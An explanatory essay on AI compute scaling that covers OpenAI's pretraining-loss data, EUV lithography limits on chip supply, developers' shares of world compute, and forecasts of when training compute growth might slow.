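Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that something has sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a 2026 model that began solving major open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among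 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the 2026 model among 2.1.

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Better algorithms explain only part of the acceleration. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investments in both research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up and may not last. The scores may also be slightly inaccurate. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity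 As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's test sample is small and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, but doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer pointed out in reply (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on an index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scores only 137. Developers can therefore improve a model a great deal without better pretraining, though reinforcement learning also takes compute.

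Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and many took far less. That is under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model. Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions, but the figure is good evidence that developers can keep improving their products without using a record amount of computing power to train each new model.

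Progress in algorithms still depends on chips. Patel says AI companies want most of their compute to go to research because the gains in efficiency are so large. Some methods also work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In Davidson's invented example, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. If training compute stopped growing, these gains would stop growing too. Davidson guesses that the effect on the pace of progress is small, but says AI companies would have to publish more data to settle it.

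AI itself might speed up the research. OpenAI says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models, and that many rapid advances in pretraining are conceivable as soon as 2027.

Even so, better algorithms have not reduced the demand for chips so far. According to Patel, GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so an H100 can produce more and better text than it could three years ago. That makes each chip more valuable, and AI companies want more of them.

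## When would a chip shortage slow the growth of training compute?

A shortage of EUV machines could slow the growth of world AI chip production in 2027 or 2028. The largest training runs could probably keep growing at their recent pace until about 2029, because the leading developers can take a larger share of the world's chips and use more of them in each run.

### How one developer can outgrow the world's chip supply

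The compute of a single training run depends on the world's supply of working chips and on two shares:

**compute of one run = world FLOP/s × developer's share × share given to the run × length of the run**

World FLOP/s here means the speed chips reach in practice. If either share rises, a developer's training compute grows faster than the chip supply. This has been happening. According to Epoch AI, frontier training compute has grown 5x a year, while sales of AI computing power have grown 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023.

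Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last column gives each central estimate as a share of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably working worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
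| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute. OpenAI's computing power had grown about 4x a year, and Anthropic's probably faster, while the world's stock of AI chips had tripled in 2025. If the two companies started with 20% and their compute grew 4x a year while the world's grew 3x, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five, after which they could grow only as fast as chip production.

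They may run out of room to increase their share sooner, because the world's stock is now growing more slowly than in that example. Epoch AI later estimated that the stock's peak speed on 8-bit numbers grew 2.6x in the year to mid-2026, as reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). If the two companies' computing power grew 4x a year while the world's grew 2.6x, their share would rise from 20% to 80% in a little over three years.

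Patel gave similar estimates in August, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He expects Anthropic and OpenAI to take about 30% of the computing power added in 2026 and 40–50% of what is added in 2027. That would give them roughly a third of the world total by the end of 2027. To hold most of it by the end of 2028, as in the title, they would need about two-thirds of the computing power added that year.

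Patel thinks they could get that much only by paying $25–50 million a year for each megawatt, instead of the usual $10–15 million. Even at that price, Google, Meta and Amazon might prefer to keep their chips. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract had already risen 60% in a year.

The second share has more room to grow. Patel estimates that AI developers have used about 50% of their compute for research, 10% for developing the models they release and 40% for serving users. He says that pretraining Anthropic's Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, that is about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

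Developers can move chips between uses quickly. In March 2026 OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, to free computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. But a company can't easily put all its chips into one training run, because they sit in many data centres that are hard to coordinate. Patel says that generating more attempts during reinforcement learning does not always produce a better model.

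Chips also earn no revenue while they are used for training. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, pointed out that a company with 20 GW might give up $200 billion a year in revenue by moving another tenth of that capacity to training. Dylan Patel still expects companies to devote a larger share to research and training, because their boards care more about building better AI than about paying dividends.

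Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that compute for training and for inference (running finished models for users) will grow at similar rates. A model trained with more compute can need less inference to give equally good answers. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times the training allows a tenth of the inference, the developer could get the same results with 10 units of each, or 20 in total instead of 101. Cutting inference much further would add more training compute than it saved in inference.

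### Growth under a lithography ceiling

The new, rough calculation below combines Patel's ceiling of 200 GW of AI chips a year in 2030 with Epoch AI's chip counts to estimate how much a limit on EUV machines would slow chip production.

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the total had tripled that year, so they added about 13 million. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents used 1.9 GW. At that ratio, the chips added in 2025 needed roughly 15 GW. Going from 15 GW in 2025 to 200 GW in 2030 allows annual additions to grow by

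(200 ÷ 15)<sup>1/5</sup> ≈ 1.7x a year

Computing power per watt is also rising. OpenAI's rose about 1.3x a year from 2023 to 2025, and the 16-bit speed per watt of whole data centres rose at about the same rate from the H100 to Rubin. New computing power could therefore grow 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2x a year, compared with 2.5x today. If half the EUV machines printed other products, the ceiling would be 100 GW and growth would be 1.9x a year.

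The difference between growing 2.5x and 2.2x a year compounds to a factor of almost two over five years. At 1.9x, chipmakers would add about a quarter as much computing power in 2030 as at 2.5x.

The next table shows when the present trend would reach the ceiling. For computing power to keep growing 2.5x a year, the gigawatts added each year have to grow 1.9x annually. Each ceiling is the number of EUV machines at the start of the year divided by 3.5, Patel's figure for machines per gigawatt. This assumes that ASML delivers the standard machines it has planned through 2028, and that deliveries then stay at 110 a year.

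| Year | Present trend, GW added | Patel's August forecast, GW | Ceiling with all machines, GW | Ceiling with half, GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 29 | 30 | 86 | 43 |
| 2027 | 55 | 50 | 104 | 52 |
| 2028 | 107 | 70 | 129 | 64 |
| 2029 | 205 | 90–100 | 160 | 80 |
| 2030 | 395 | – | 191 | 96 |

The trend reaches the ceiling in 2027 if AI uses half the EUV machines, and between 2028 and 2029 if it uses all of them. Patel's forecast is below the trend by 2028. Assuming the same 1.3x efficiency gain, it implies that new computing power will grow about 2.2x in 2027 and 1.8x a year in 2028 and 2029. It would also require AI to use more than half of all EUV capacity from 2028.

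If faster machines raised every ceiling by a quarter, the crossing would come only about six months later, because the trend rises much faster than the ceilings do.

The conversion from chips to power is less certain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives just over 10 GW for 15 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the 2025 additions would be about 9 GW instead of 15 GW, and the two ceilings would allow growth of 2.4x and 2.1x a year. But 15 GW fits better with Patel's 30 GW for 2026, since additions would have to more than triple in one year to get there from 9 GW.

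The calculation also assumes that a gigawatt of chips in 2030 will need as many EUV exposures as a gigawatt of Rubins. If designers improve efficiency by using more silicon per watt, the ceiling will be lower.

### How long the largest runs could keep growing

The same approach can be used to estimate roughly when growth in training compute might slow. The estimate starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in July 2025. An H100 training on 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation performs about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in five months. The table shows the share of all AI chips sold by the end of the previous year that a single five-month run would need. The first figure in each cell assumes that new computing power grows 2.2x a year, and the second assumes 1.9x.

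| Run finishing in mid- | Training compute grows 4x a year | Training compute grows 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% or 2% | 3% or 3% |
| 2028 | 3% or 3% | 6% or 7% |
| 2029 | 5% or 7% | 13% or 17% |
| 2030 | 9% or 15% | 28% or 45% |

If a developer had 30% of the world's chips and put a third of them into one training run, the run would use 10% of the total. On that assumption, training compute growing 5x a year would have to slow between late 2028 and mid-2029, and compute growing 4x a year would have to slow about a year later. Extending the run from five months to nine, the most economical length, would postpone both dates by seven months to a year.

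These dates would be later if the frontier is already behind the 5x trend, as Nesov's estimate for 2026 suggests. They would be earlier if no developer gets close to 30% of the world's chips, or if companies use most of their chips for research and serving customers. Safety decisions could also slow the largest runs before a chip shortage does. Patel noted in August that OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks. He also argued that companies that hold back their best models earn less from each chip and so can't bid as much for new ones.

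### Earlier forecasts of a slowdown

The cost of the largest training run rose about 250-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, despite years of predictions that training compute would soon become too expensive. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) argued that progress along existing lines was rapidly becoming economically and technically unsustainable, and that developers would need far more efficient methods or would have to accept slower progress. Developers did find more efficient methods, but they also kept spending more.

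Lohn and Musser (2022), in a Georgetown University report also called *AI and Compute*, extended OpenAI's trend of a doubling every 3.4 months. They calculated that by 2026 the largest model would cost as much to train as US GDP, and concluded that growth had to slow within a few years and might already have slowed. They were right that the trend could not last. Compute grew about 1,700-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, compared with the roughly 300,000-fold growth that doubling every 3.4 months would have produced. But compute still grew 4x to 5x a year and remained a major source of progress.

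Both forecasts underestimated how much developers would pay once AI products earned money. Their error is only weak evidence against a slowdown caused by chip supply, because a company can decide to spend ten times as much within a year but cannot get ten times as many EUV machines in that time at any price.

Training compute is growing 4x a year, faster than mobile phones (2x a year), solar power (1.5x) or human genome sequencing (3.3x) grew during their fastest periods, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*.

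Forecasters have also been too cautious about the supply of chips and power. Epoch AI once thought it plausible that the world would have more than 100 GW of AI data centres by 2030. On Patel's August figures, the world would pass 100 GW around the end of 2027.

### Current forecasts

*AI in 2030* gives the most confident forecast of continued growth. It projects that training compute will grow 4–5x a year until 2030, when the largest run would use about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. It reviews possible shortages of data, power and chips and identifies none that would clearly stop the trend. Investment is the main uncertainty, though clusters already planned should support growth until 2028.

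A run of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would need only about 10 million H100-equivalents for five months. That is 2–3% of the chips sold by the end of 2029 under the two ceilings, so this part of the forecast could hold even in a severe shortage. But reaching 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in mid-2030 would require average growth of only 2.9x a year from Grok 4. If growth continued at 4x or 5x a year, the largest run would be well past 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by then.

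Epoch AI has also published a more pessimistic argument, based on the time between planning a project and using the result. This lead time grows with the size of the investment:

| Main task | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
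| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors can't be sure that a thousandfold increase in compute will pay off, so they are likely to increase it in stages and see what each stage earns. If each tenfold increase adds about a year of lead time, they wait longer at every stage. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI's stock of computing power was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but the accumulated delays would postpone that to about 2035.

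The size of the effect is a guess. Epoch AI says that each tenfold increase might add only four months, and that urgent projects can go much faster. xAI, for example, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The argument applies to a company's total compute, so training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two by taking a larger share of that total.

So far, AI developers have not waited. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic was more careful. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had feared bankruptcy if revenue grew more slowly than expected, and that the company then had to turn to lower-quality suppliers. The clearest examples of waiting are TSMC and the memory makers, further back in the supply chain.

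*Slowdown After 2028* puts the slowdown at a similar date, based on limits to funding. It estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55x a year and their cost 2.35x. A system on that trend would cost $140 billion in 2028, which is just about plausible. By 2030 it would cost $770 billion, which is plausible only if AI has become enormously profitable. Once spending stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4x a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

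One reader of the analysis calculated the later growth from chip supply instead. If chip production grew 1.3x a year and chips improved 1.2x a year, compute would grow 1.56x a year. The author agreed that about 1.55x was reasonable if spending kept rising slowly. Another commenter expected chip factories to run short of capacity around 2028, but thought AI progress would not slow noticeably until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to make full use of the compute they have.

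Funding looks less restrictive now than when that analysis appeared. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. An August case study of the company, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But money could become the limit again once the leading companies have taken most of the world's chips. For training compute to keep growing 4x a year while price-performance improves 1.49x a year, world spending on AI hardware would have to grow 2.7x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach almost $20 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of what the world economy produces today.

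### What a slowdown would delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how slower compute growth would affect what AI can do. It measured this by the time horizon, which is how long a human would need to do the software tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

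In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments. Compute and the time horizon have both grown at steady exponential rates, which leads to a simple relation:

**growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute**

If compute takes twice as long to double, so does the time horizon. As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both, the time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate, though it levelled off slightly for the largest models. Two families are too few to confirm the relation.

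They then applied it to OpenAI's own spending plans, which implied slower growth in compute from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that does so 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. A chip shortage that slowed compute growth by the same amount would cause the same delays. But the model assumes that compute, not the number of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. If AI systems could do the research and make large advances without more chips, the delays would be shorter.

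### Could AI speed up chip manufacture?

Better AI might also relieve the shortage by helping companies make chips, but much of the work takes a fixed amount of time. Even if AI did all of the engineers' desk work at ten times human speed, a wafer would still spend months in the factory. Engineers can't fully predict how a change in one step will cause defects hundreds of steps later, so they have to make wafers, check them for defects and try again. New EUV optics take more than a year to make. Robots would add little in the most advanced factories, where machines already move the wafers and people mostly do maintenance.

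More accurate simulation could reduce the number of trial wafers, and AI could shorten planning, permit applications and staff training. Epoch AI suggests that robots might also speed up construction. These gains would still take time to reach EUV production, because each new machine depends on a long chain of suppliers.

In the August interview, Dwarkesh Patel argued that the shortage would not last, because the rewards are so large that someone would surely pay for more mirrors. He estimated that about $6 billion of factory investment can produce chips for one gigawatt of data centres every year. If each gigawatt earned $100 billion a year, those chips would bring in more than $1 trillion over five years. At $50 billion per gigawatt, Dylan Patel's figure for Anthropic's best results, they would still bring in about $750 billion.

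Dylan Patel agreed that production would expand, but said news of higher demand takes a long time to reach suppliers. ZEISS had only recently accepted that ASML would need enough mirrors for 100 EUV machines a year. He thought $10 billion for ZEISS would change its plans, but every other company in the supply chain would need similar support. He did not expect that support in the next two years, because AI companies' revenue was still far below the industry's capital spending. Most of that revenue also goes to AI companies and their suppliers of chips and data centres, so a mirror maker has much less reason to risk expanding than the total revenue suggests.

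Using AI to improve the EUV machines that chipmakers already own may bring quicker gains, because many of these machines run far below their rated speed. Better scheduling, maintenance and fault detection could close part of that gap without new mirrors.
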